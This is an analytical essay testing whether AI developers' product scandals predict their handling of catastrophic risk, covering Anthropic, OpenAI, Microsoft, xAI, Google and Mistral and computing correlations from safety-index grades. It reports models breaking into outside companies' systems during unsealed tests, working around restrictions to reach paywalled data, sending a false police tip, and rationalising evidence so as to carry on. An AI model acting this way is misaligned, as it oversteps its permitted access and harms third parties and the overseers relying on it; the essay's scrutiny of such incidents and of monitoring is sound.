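| Early Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 9 |
| Three other Claude models enter outside systems | April 2026 onwards | July 24 | July 30 |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | July 2026 | July 28 | August 4 |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 9 |

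AISI did much better on this measure. Its *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during the evaluation. Anthropic quickly published its first three incidents once it had found them, so its main weakness in those cases was detection.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip along with other cases, including models that worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Some of the cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. Most were examples of what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Mythos 5 had behaved similarly, on a larger scale and with different consequences, when it could not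 find the hidden data.

### Does the response reveal more than the failure?

A failure can surprise a careful company, but the company has less excuse for what happens after it learns of the problem. It is worth checking whether the company identifies a specific cause, admits any earlier warnings, changes its process, and avoids repeating the failure.

OpenAI's second post-mortem on GPT-4o's flattery did well on the first three. In it, OpenAI named the thumbs-up signal, admitted that testers had felt uneasy, and promised to let a model's behaviour block a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the launch of an Astra model because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, which is consistent with that promise. The cancellation is better evidence than the promise, but one cancelled launch doesn't prove that the new process works, especially since staff were worried about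 monitoring at the time.

xAI was also fairly specific in May and July 2025, and each time it announced a remedy. But the remedies it promised in May did not prevent the July failure, which was at least the third time that year that a change to Grok's instructions had gone live without anyone at xAI stopping it. By the time of the sexualised images, the company was hardly offering explanations at all.

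A repeated failure is informative because a careful company's fixes usually work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same control fails again within a few months at 10% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones. An observer who starts with a 40% probability that a developer is careless should raise it to 77% after a repeat and lower it to 27% if there is none. This reasoning applies only if the same control fails both times. Grok's sexualised images were not a repeat of the July failure, because they came mainly from what xAI had chosen to allow.

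Anthropic's response changed over three months. On July 30 it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and compared them favourably with OpenAI's incident. It noted that its most recent model had stopped after identifying its target as real, and said that this and the other differences between the incidents gave it "cautious optimism".

In the September assessment, Anthropic retracted much of that, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. The reassuring example had mostly been luck, since the research model stopped again only about 5% of the time when researchers reran it from the point where it had stopped.

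Anthropic also admitted that it had several earlier warnings. Its system cards had described milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness. Engineers call such early signs precursors, and the early damage to the space shuttle's O-rings is an example. In the spring, the company had been creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, but some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. No customer could have inferred this from Claude's answers, yet it may be the most important admission in any of Anthropic's reports, because the same training process produces its products and its most dangerous models.

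Anthropic changed a good deal in response. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to seal their environments by default, check that tasks can be solved, and give models explicit limits. It is too early to judge whether these changes will prevent a repeat. The false tip does not count as one, because the model sent it before Anthropic made any of the changes. But in October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", which suggests that the August measures left a gap.

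#### Candour and publicity

A candid report can also be good publicity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the July disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and Chirag Mehta, an analyst at the firm, parodied Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." A company that sells powerful models benefits from stories about their power, and sounding frank also helps if it presents itself as the careful developer.

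The objection has some force, particularly against the July report, whose most flattering points held up worst. But a company's motive matters less than whether a careless company could easily publish the same thing. Almost any company can write that it takes safety seriously. A company takes a bigger risk when it admits releasing the worse-behaved of two versions because staff preferred using that one, since customers, regulators and rivals can all quote the admission against it.

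Outside investigators make a report still harder to use as publicity, because the company can't write their findings, though it could still gain from favourable ones. AISI published its own analysis of the British incident on the same day as Anthropic's. METR's agreement gives it access to records beyond the period of the break-ins and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs.

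Searching harder for failures can also make a developer's record look worse, as it did for hospitals that scanned more patients for blood clots. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. If Anthropic had checked only a random tenth of those runs, it would have had a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of finding none of the six, even if its reviewers recognised every break-in they saw. It could then have honestly reported that it knew of no incidents.

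It would help to know how many records each developer has searched and who found each incident. If a company has checked only a few thousand runs, its lack of reported incidents should not be reassuring. Victims can't be relied on to notice the incidents that developers miss. The first two companies that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the Philadelphia police found the false tip in the website's records only after Anthropic had told them about it.

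## Did labs that failed in public also neglect catastrophic risk?

If the carry-over view is right, a developer should look careless about catastrophic risk around the time of its scandals, and developers with few scandals should look more careful. Court testimony, leaks and the companies' own documents allow a rough check. The check works best for events within a year or so of each other, because a developer's staff and rules can change completely over longer periods.

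### Microsoft, OpenAI and the India test

Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed the board's review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, and the review included assessing the model's capabilities. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. It wrote that the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them on several models, including GPT-4.

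The passage leaves out that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The public first heard of this in June 2024, when current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn about risks. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke to the New York Times. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his only specific complaint in the article was a second-hand account that some staff thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4.

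Shaw was wrong. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Windows Central reports the same, but it relies on the Journal and so probably on the same reporting. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated the episode for the New Yorker in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft confirmed after the New Yorker article that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, but this account is second-hand and the date of the confirmation is doubtful.

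#### Which model, and who knew

The confusion about the model probably arose because Microsoft tested chatbots in India for years. In its February 2023 statement to Semafor, Microsoft mentioned only "earlier models" and left out the 2022 GPT-4 test. The New Yorker loosely called the Indian system an early version of ChatGPT, although ChatGPT originally ran on an older model than GPT-4. Nobody has established which model generated the November 2022 message calling Deepa Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". If it was GPT-4, the model she complained about should not have been available to her.

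Sam Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without mentioning the test, according to a New Yorker account quoted in *OpenAI #16*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter. Some employees knew about it before the directors did. One of them asked Tasha McCauley, a director, as she was leaving a board meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that "it just was kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Perhaps the advice came from less senior staff, or Microsoft went ahead without telling the people who had objected.

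There were other disputes about the safety board. In winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Mira Murati's testimony that Altman had misled her about a review concerned the same board. She still backed his return in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

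Altman denies trying to deceive the board. OpenAI has also pointed to an independent review of his firing, which concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development (statement in Fortune, 2024). But that finding is about the directors' motives and doesn't settle whether Altman told them the truth about the reviews. Mowshowitz notes that the investigators never released a report.

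#### Was the February 2023 launch reviewed?

Kokotajlo told the Times that after the safety board learned of the India test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Shaw replied that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. It is unclear what this predecessor was, because Microsoft had dated the board's procedures to 2021. Shaw may have meant an earlier form of the same board.

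The Bing launch probably went through a joint review. Microsoft's 2023 document supports Shaw's account, although it may refer to a review of the finished GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, not the early version in Bing. Shaw's word alone is weak evidence, because he was mistaken about India in the same exchange. If the board did review the Bing launch, the review did not prevent the release of a chatbot that threatened its users, though the board may have been looking for more serious dangers.

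Rosie Campbell conceded at the trial that the model tested in India did not pose a great risk, so the test is evidence of how Microsoft treated the safety review, which it bypassed, rather than of danger to Indian users. A few months later, Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Someone who concluded from Bing's threats in February 2023 that Microsoft had been cutting corners on the review of powerful models would have been right, 16 months before the public heard about the India test.

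This is the closest match at any developer between a scandal and a lapse in handling catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence for the carry-over view than it looks, however, because both events concern the same product and the same partnership. They show that Microsoft was in a hurry with Bing, but not that it was equally careless with unrelated models.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

OpenAI wrote its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in late 2023. Its first big test was GPT-4o in spring 2024, a year before the update that made the model flatter people. Three people told the Washington Post (republished in the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company invited employees to a party for the model before testing had begun. According to Fortune (2024),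 the staff had nine days to do the testing.

An OpenAI spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company had not cut corners (Windows Central). Both sides could be right, because a team working long hours can finish every test on a list in nine days and still have little time to investigate an odd result, especially when the staff know that the launch party is already planned. Jacob Hilton had described this problem in June 2024, before the Post's article came out, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. He called the framework "well-drafted and thorough" but warned that the teams applying it might have little recourse if they got too little time.

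The hurried tests do not seem to have led OpenAI to release a dangerous model. In the system card it published that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously, and medium risk for persuasion. Its rules allowed it to release models rated medium or lower. As in India, the harm was slight, but the way the company treated its own procedure was worrying.

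The problem apparently persisted in April 2025. Storyboard18 relays a Financial Times report, based on eight sources, that OpenAI had recently given evaluators only a few days to test new models and that testing had become less rigorous. OpenAI, which was about to release its next big model, o3, replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But the flattering version of GPT-4o also did well on automated tests, and OpenAI launched it about a week after o3 despite its testers' unease. OpenAI therefore overruled doubts about a product in the same month that it was reportedly rushing its tests for severe dangers.

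Similarly, OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's total, and a researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If its total had later doubled, the promised amount would have been 10% of the new total. For 1–2% to fulfill the promise, the total would have had to grow 10 to 20 times before OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. That much growth in less than a year is very unlikely, so OpenAI almost certainly broke the promise by a wide margin. Jan Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him that the commitment had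 never been realistic.

OpenAI has also acted carefully at times. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added the safeguards its framework requires for such models, without definite proof that it was. In September 2026 it called off the launch of an Astra model. *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers a month later, and that they warned this could deter colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts. OpenAI's record since 2022 is mixed, with several serious lapses, and some of the worst reported ones did not happen near its scandals. In spring 2024, ChatGPT's behavior was fairly good, while the company was rushing GPT-4o's safety tests and giving its Superalignment team too little computing power.

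### xAI

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after Grok called itself MechaHitler. It published no system card, so outsiders could not tell which dangers the company had tested for or what it had found.

Researchers at two of xAI's rivals objected publicly. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said it was "reckless" to launch without any documentation of safety testing. He acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems of their own, but argued that they at least did something to assess safety before a release and documented the results.

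Both men had an interest in making xAI look bad, but their central claim, that xAI had published no safety documentation, was true and anyone could check it. The stronger claim that xAI had done no testing was false. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4.

xAI released the system card on August 20, about six weeks after the model. OpenAI had taken about twelve weeks to publish the one for GPT-4o, which weakens the complaint somewhat when it comes from an OpenAI employee. But OpenAI had at least announced at the launch that GPT-4o scored no higher than medium risk in any category of its framework. xAI's card also showed why the wait mattered. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4 did better than human experts at solving practical problems in virology experiments. The company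 described filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons, but for six weeks the public had no official account of either the ability or the protection.

The company had missed a deadline even before this. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework, which applied only to future models not yet in development, and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed on May 10 without one. Four days later, someone changed Grok's instructions so that it talked about "white genocide". The final framework came out with the Grok 4 model card in August.

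xAI's rule on loss of control is weak. xAI considers a model acceptable if it lies less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will state something it does not believe when pressured to. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, and its successor, Grok 4.1, lied up to 49% of the time, just under the limit. The rule is weak because it allows such a high rate of lying, and because honesty on such a test is only loosely related to whether people can keep a model under control. In xAI's favour, it published a number that outsiders could check, and it released the Grok 4.1 model card with the model.

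By early 2026, after departures from its small safety team, xAI seemed to have few people left to apply any of this. In February, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company. Musk responded that safety was everyone's job at his companies and did not belong to a separate department. That could work if every engineer had the time and authority to stop a release, but the unreviewed changes to Grok suggest that not every engineer at xAI did.

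Musk also testified at the OpenAI trial that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them (*Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*). This is a small point, because companies usually call them system cards or model cards and he may not have recognised the term. But a chief executive who regularly discussed such documents with his staff would probably have guessed what it meant.

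xAI is the best case for the carry-over view. Its product failures and its lapses on catastrophic risk happened in the same months, at a company where the same few people seem to have dealt with both. They also look alike, because in each case xAI released something first and added the documentation or the limits once outsiders had complained.

### Google

Google's worst scandal and its worst lapse on catastrophic risk were more than a year apart. The company stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024. In March, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which described tests of whether Gemini models could persuade and deceive people, carry out cyberattacks, spread copies of themselves, and reason about their own situation. It was among the most detailed public accounts of such testing by any developer at the time.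 In May, Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

Anyone who judged how carefully Google handled catastrophic risk by its image generator's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers would therefore have been misled. The researchers had presumably started the evaluations well before the scandal, so the evaluations can't have been a response to it.

The lapse came in spring 2025, when Gemini's behaviour was causing Google little embarrassment. On March 25 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models available, without a system card. A short one followed about three weeks later, and critics complained that it was sparse and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller technical report came out in June. Google defended itself by saying that the March release was experimental and that it publishes such documents when a model becomes generally available.

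The defence is weak because the public could already use the model, and a model can help someone build a weapon regardless of how its developer labels it. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, and made related promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promises.

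Late reporting is a less serious failing than late testing, and the June report showed that Google had tested the model against its thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, so Google was speeding up its work on protections, which is how its framework was meant to work. But Google neglected to tell the public in time, which matters because outsiders can't object to a release if they learn the test results months later.

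### Anthropic

Before 2026, Anthropic had no product scandal comparable to those of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI or xAI. It also had a reputation for taking catastrophic risk more seriously than its rivals did, and some of its conduct supported that reputation. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against people seeking help with biological and similar weapons, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

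In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, whatever its competitors did. That commitment was the closest any leading developer had come to the IAEA's idea of safety as an overriding priority. The new version sets goals and requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on risk. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, but it has no such duty if it thinks it is level with its competitors or behind them.

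Criticism of Anthropic grew much louder in the autumn. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The centre's director, Hendrycks, had advised Anthropic's rival xAI the year before, though that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

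Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had already explained the February change to TIME. He said that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". On the charge of racing, the company has argued for years that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the front than to leave the lead to others.

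Kaplan's argument has some merit, because the world might be no safer if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took its customers and researchers. But every company in the race could make the same argument, and a commitment to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Abandoning the commitment is some evidence of how Anthropic would act when safety and competition conflict, though weaker evidence than an actual refusal to pause. Withdrawing a promise openly is also arguably more honest than leaving it in place but unfulfilled, as OpenAI did with the computing power it promised to Superalignment.

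The dispute shows that taking care over catastrophic risk involves both carrying out tests and precautions properly and being willing to stop, and that a developer can do one without the other. Sloppy products could plausibly be evidence of careless testing, since both products and tests depend on routine discipline. It is hard to see how they could be evidence of whether a developer would stop. Claude was well-mannered, but that gave no hint that Anthropic would drop its promise to pause, and neither would ruder behavior.

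Anthropic's record on the first part also got worse in 2026. Its models broke into real companies' systems during tests it had failed to seal off, which customers using Claude had no reason to expect.

### Mistral

Mistral, a French developer, has had little bad publicity but has not published a safety framework. In Seoul in May 2024, it and other companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had at least produced a draft by then.

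Mistral's lack of scandals is weak evidence about how it handles risk, because it has far fewer users than ChatGPT or Gemini and gets less attention from journalists outside France. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a security company, tested two of Mistral's models that can interpret images. It reported that they were 60 times as likely as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce material about the sexual exploitation of children, and 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells protection against such outputs, so it had a commercial reason to publish alarming figures. Even if the true ratios are much smaller, Mistral's models would have been easier to misuse, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed the findings.

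Mistral's models have usually been less capable than the best American ones, so they can probably do less damage and need a less elaborate safety framework. The company has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework and give it to regulators. Mistral may therefore have rules that the public cannot see. But it lets anyone download many of its models and cannot withdraw or repair those copies, so care before release is more important.

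### Comparing the six developers

The table sorts developers by whether they have had a major product failure and how well they have handled catastrophic risk. A developer has a weaker record if there is good evidence that it bypassed, seriously rushed or never published one of its main controls.

| | Weaker record on catastrophic risk | Stronger record on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Major product failures | Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Google |
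| Few product failures | Mistral | Anthropic |

Three of the four developers with major product failures have a weaker record, compared with one of the two without. This fits the carry-over view, but only very loosely. If the four weaker records were assigned at random among the six developers, at least three would go to the four with product failures 60% of the time. Even if Google and Mistral swapped columns, making the match perfect, that result would happen by chance once in 15 times, which is more often than the usual standard of one in 20. Six developers are too few for this kind of table to confirm either view.

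The result also depends on judgements on which reasonable people differ. Someone who signed the November statement would put Anthropic in the left-hand column, so both developers with few product failures would have a weaker record and the association would reverse. Someone impressed by OpenAI's cancelled launch might move OpenAI to the right, which would make the share with a weaker record one half in both rows. Microsoft and OpenAI are also not fully independent cases, because they shared a safety board and Microsoft's main lapse concerned OpenAI's model.

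A scandal also leads people to examine a developer more closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of developers have a serious lapse on catastrophic risk, whether or not they have had a product scandal. If journalists, lawyers and former employees uncover 70% of the lapses at developers with scandals but only 30% at the others, the public will know of a lapse at 42% of developers with scandals and 18% of those without. Developers with scandals would then seem more than twice as likely to have a lapse, even though the true rate is the same in both groups.

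Something like this has probably happened. Much of what is known about the Deployment Safety Board comes from two investigations of Altman and a lawsuit by a co-founder who had become a competitor. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the New Yorker's reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal memos that described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Nobody has investigated Mistral as thoroughly or questioned its executives under oath about which reviews they skipped. Such scrutiny might make Mistral look worse than OpenAI, or it might reveal careful habits that Mistral never wrote down.

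Some companies always get more attention than others, so comparing a developer with itself at different times avoids part of this problem. xAI's record supports the carry-over view, Google's counts against it, and OpenAI's is mixed. OpenAI hurried its tests in April 2025, at the time of the flattery, but it also hurried them in May 2024, when ChatGPT had no failure on that scale.

The written record can also make a developer look more or less careful than it was. In 2023, Microsoft's account of the Deployment Safety Board described a sensible procedure, in place since 2021, and gave no sign that the company had bypassed it in India. Until August 2025, the record contained almost nothing about Grok 4, although xAI had tested it. The most informative evidence about the leading developers has mostly come from insiders, who tend to speak only after leaving or when a court requires it.

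## Do ratings of present harms and catastrophic-risk practice agree?

Journalists and courts have examined some developers far more closely than others. Grading every company on the same questions avoids part of that problem. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, does this for nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index grades each company in six areas, including one on present harms and three on catastrophic risk. These grades allow a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between product care and catastrophic-risk care.

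### Who grades the companies, and on what

The institute's staff collected evidence for 37 indicators, mostly from public sources such as system cards, research papers and news reports. They also surveyed the nine companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F against fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

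The Current Harms area has nine indicators, only one of which closely resembles a visible product failure. Four are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models. Three cover privacy, watermarking of AI output, and protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The last two, new in this edition, cover military use and the company's record of major incidents, including its response.

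The experts could weigh these indicators as they liked, and scandals clearly affected how some of them graded. They criticised xAI for Grok's sexualised images and gave it an F. But a company could also score well here mainly because its best model passes tests. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm.

Three areas concern catastrophic risk. Risk Assessment covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities and outside testing, Safety Frameworks covers the quality of a company's published rules, and Existential Safety covers a company's plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. The table shows the grades and their values on the American grade-point scale that the institute uses.

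| Company | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | B- (2.7) | D+ (1.3) |
| OpenAI | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | D (1.0) |
| Meta | D- (0.7) | D+ (1.3) | C- (1.7) | F (0) |
| Z.ai | C- (1.7) | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F (0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- (1.7) | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F (0) |
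| xAI | F (0) | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) | F (0) |
| DeepSeek | D- (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) |

(Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese. Microsoft is not in the index.)

### Working out the correlations

The institute published no correlations, so the ones here are original calculations from its letter grades. Correlating two areas involves multiplying each company's distance from the average in one area by its distance from the average in the other. The product is positive if the company is on the same side of the average in both areas and negative if it is on opposite sides. The average is 1.28 points for Current Harms and 0.99 for Risk Assessment.

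| Company | Distance from average, Current Harms | Distance from average, Risk Assessment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.86 |
| OpenAI | 0.72 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.72 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| Meta | −0.58 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Z.ai | 0.42 | −0.99 | −0.42 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.42 | −0.99 | −0.42 |
| xAI | −1.28 | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek | −0.58 | −0.99 | 0.57 |
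| Mistral | −1.28 | −0.99 | 1.26 |

Before rounding, the products add up to 4.95. The squared distances add up to 7.36 for Current Harms and 9.25 for Risk Assessment. The correlation is the first sum divided by the square root of the other two multiplied together:

4.95 / √(7.36 × 9.25) = 0.60

The same steps give the other correlations with Current Harms. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the nine companies were a random sample from a bell curve.

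| Area | All nine companies | 95% range | Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0.60 | −0.11 to 0.90 | −0.33 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Existential Safety | 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.95 | Cannot be calculated |

The apparent support for the carry-over view depends on the top three companies. The figures for all nine companies suggest a fairly high ρ, but without those three, the association with Risk Assessment turns negative and the one with Safety Frameworks almost vanishes. The correlation with Existential Safety can't be calculated for the other six because they all got an F.

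The association therefore comes mostly from the gap between three developers and the rest. The top three average 2.23 points for Current Harms and 2.30 for Risk Assessment, while the other six average 0.80 and 0.33. If every company had its group's average grades, the products would add up to 5.64, more than the actual 4.95. The gap between the groups accounts for more than all of the association with Risk Assessment and about 90% of the one with Safety Frameworks.

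The top three have all built large safety programmes, which are a more likely explanation for their ratings than money, since Meta and Alibaba are also well resourced. These programmes both improve a chatbot's answers and produce the tests and documents that the experts were grading. The top three have also had some of the most capable models in the world, so governments and researchers have pressed them harder on both subjects.

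This kind of association is useful for some decisions, such as choosing between OpenAI and Mistral, whose Current Harms grades would reveal something about their catastrophic-risk practice. It wouldn't help someone choose between OpenAI and Google, because both have a C for Current Harms. Among the other six companies, one with a better Current Harms grade than another might well have worse tests for dangerous capabilities.

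Six companies are too few to establish even that much. The −0.33 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.90 to 0.66. The letter grades also hide differences, because the institute seems to round its averages down. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. Similarly, an F could stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. If Z.ai and Alibaba had only just missed a D- for Risk Assessment, and every other score were at the bottom of its range, the correlation would be 0.29 instead of −0.33.

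### The halo effect and shared evidence

The halo effect is the tendency of a general impression to influence judgements about particular qualities. A teacher who likes a pupil may mark the pupil's handwriting and arithmetic too generously, so that the two marks agree more closely than the two skills do. The same could happen in the index, because one expert could grade a company in several areas. An expert who regards Anthropic as the responsible developer might give it the benefit of the doubt in all of them.

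A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a general impression of the company accounts for a share h of the variation in each area's grades, and that the rest reflects real differences in care, which correlate at ρ. If the impression is unrelated to those real differences, the grades will correlate at

h + (1 − h) × ρ

With an observed correlation of 0.60 and an h of 0.3, the true correlation, ρ, would be 0.43. If h were 0.6, ρ would be zero, and the halo effect alone would explain why the grades agree.

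Nobody outside the institute can estimate h, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Not every expert graded every area, which should reduce the effect. Averaging several experts' grades also cancels out personal likes and dislikes, but not the influence of a reputation that all of them have heard about. A general impression may also be justified, since an expert who has followed a company for years may know things about how it works that could rightly affect more than one grade. A better test would have separate panels grade each area, ideally from evidence with the company names removed, though most experts would recognise the companies anyway.

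The experts' comments suggest that they don't fully separate the areas. When assessing Existential Safety, one cited psychosis and suicide among chatbot users as a reason to doubt alignment as the main safety strategy. For Risk Assessment, another complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and are out of touch with real risks, including death. Both may be right, but they were partly grading catastrophic-risk practice by present harms, which makes agreement between the grades less surprising. The indicators overlap too. One set of benchmarks in Current Harms measures resistance to misuse and honesty under pressure, which would also matter in a catastrophe.

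The shared evidence is probably a bigger problem than the halo effect. Experts can find something to credit in almost every area when a company publishes long system cards, but a company that publishes little gets low grades in every area, whatever it does in private. The Future of Life Institute grades openness separately, under Information Sharing, and counts whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Current Harms correlates with Information Sharing at 0.79, more strongly than with any of the three areas on catastrophic risk. This is consistent with openness raising all the grades, though careful companies may also simply be more open.

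The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that its focus on what it can document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". That is a serious limitation here because the carry-over view is largely a claim about safety culture. The index would rate a company badly on catastrophic risk if it had excellent habits but wrote none of them down.

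### Companies that do not fit the pattern

Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba are the only companies with negative products in the calculation above. Meta looks worse on present harms than on catastrophic risk. The experts called it notorious for child-safety problems, citing a $375 million jury finding, and also mentioned incidents with sexual companion chatbots. But they praised the threat modelling in its safety framework, which analyses how people could use a model to cause a disaster. The framework has gaps, especially on chemical and biological weapons, and gives Meta's board no power over releases. Still, someone who judged Meta only by its scandals would have expected a grade lower than its C-.

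Z.ai and Alibaba depart from the pattern in the opposite direction. Both got a C- for Current Harms, and the experts found Alibaba's benchmark results better than they had expected. A straight line fitted to the nine companies' grades would put both at a D+ in Risk Assessment, but both got an F. Neither has published a safety framework. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative on safety. Rules on what a chatbot may say could well produce a well-behaved chatbot without any tests for weapons knowledge, as the divergence view would predict. But the companies may also run tests that they don't publish.

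xAI is an odder case. It has the worst possible grade for present harms, but it beat Z.ai and Alibaba in both Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, because it has at least published a framework and some test results. The experts found "gaping holes" in those tests and considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding. Its lead over the two Chinese companies may therefore say more about paperwork than about care.

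### Two models from one company

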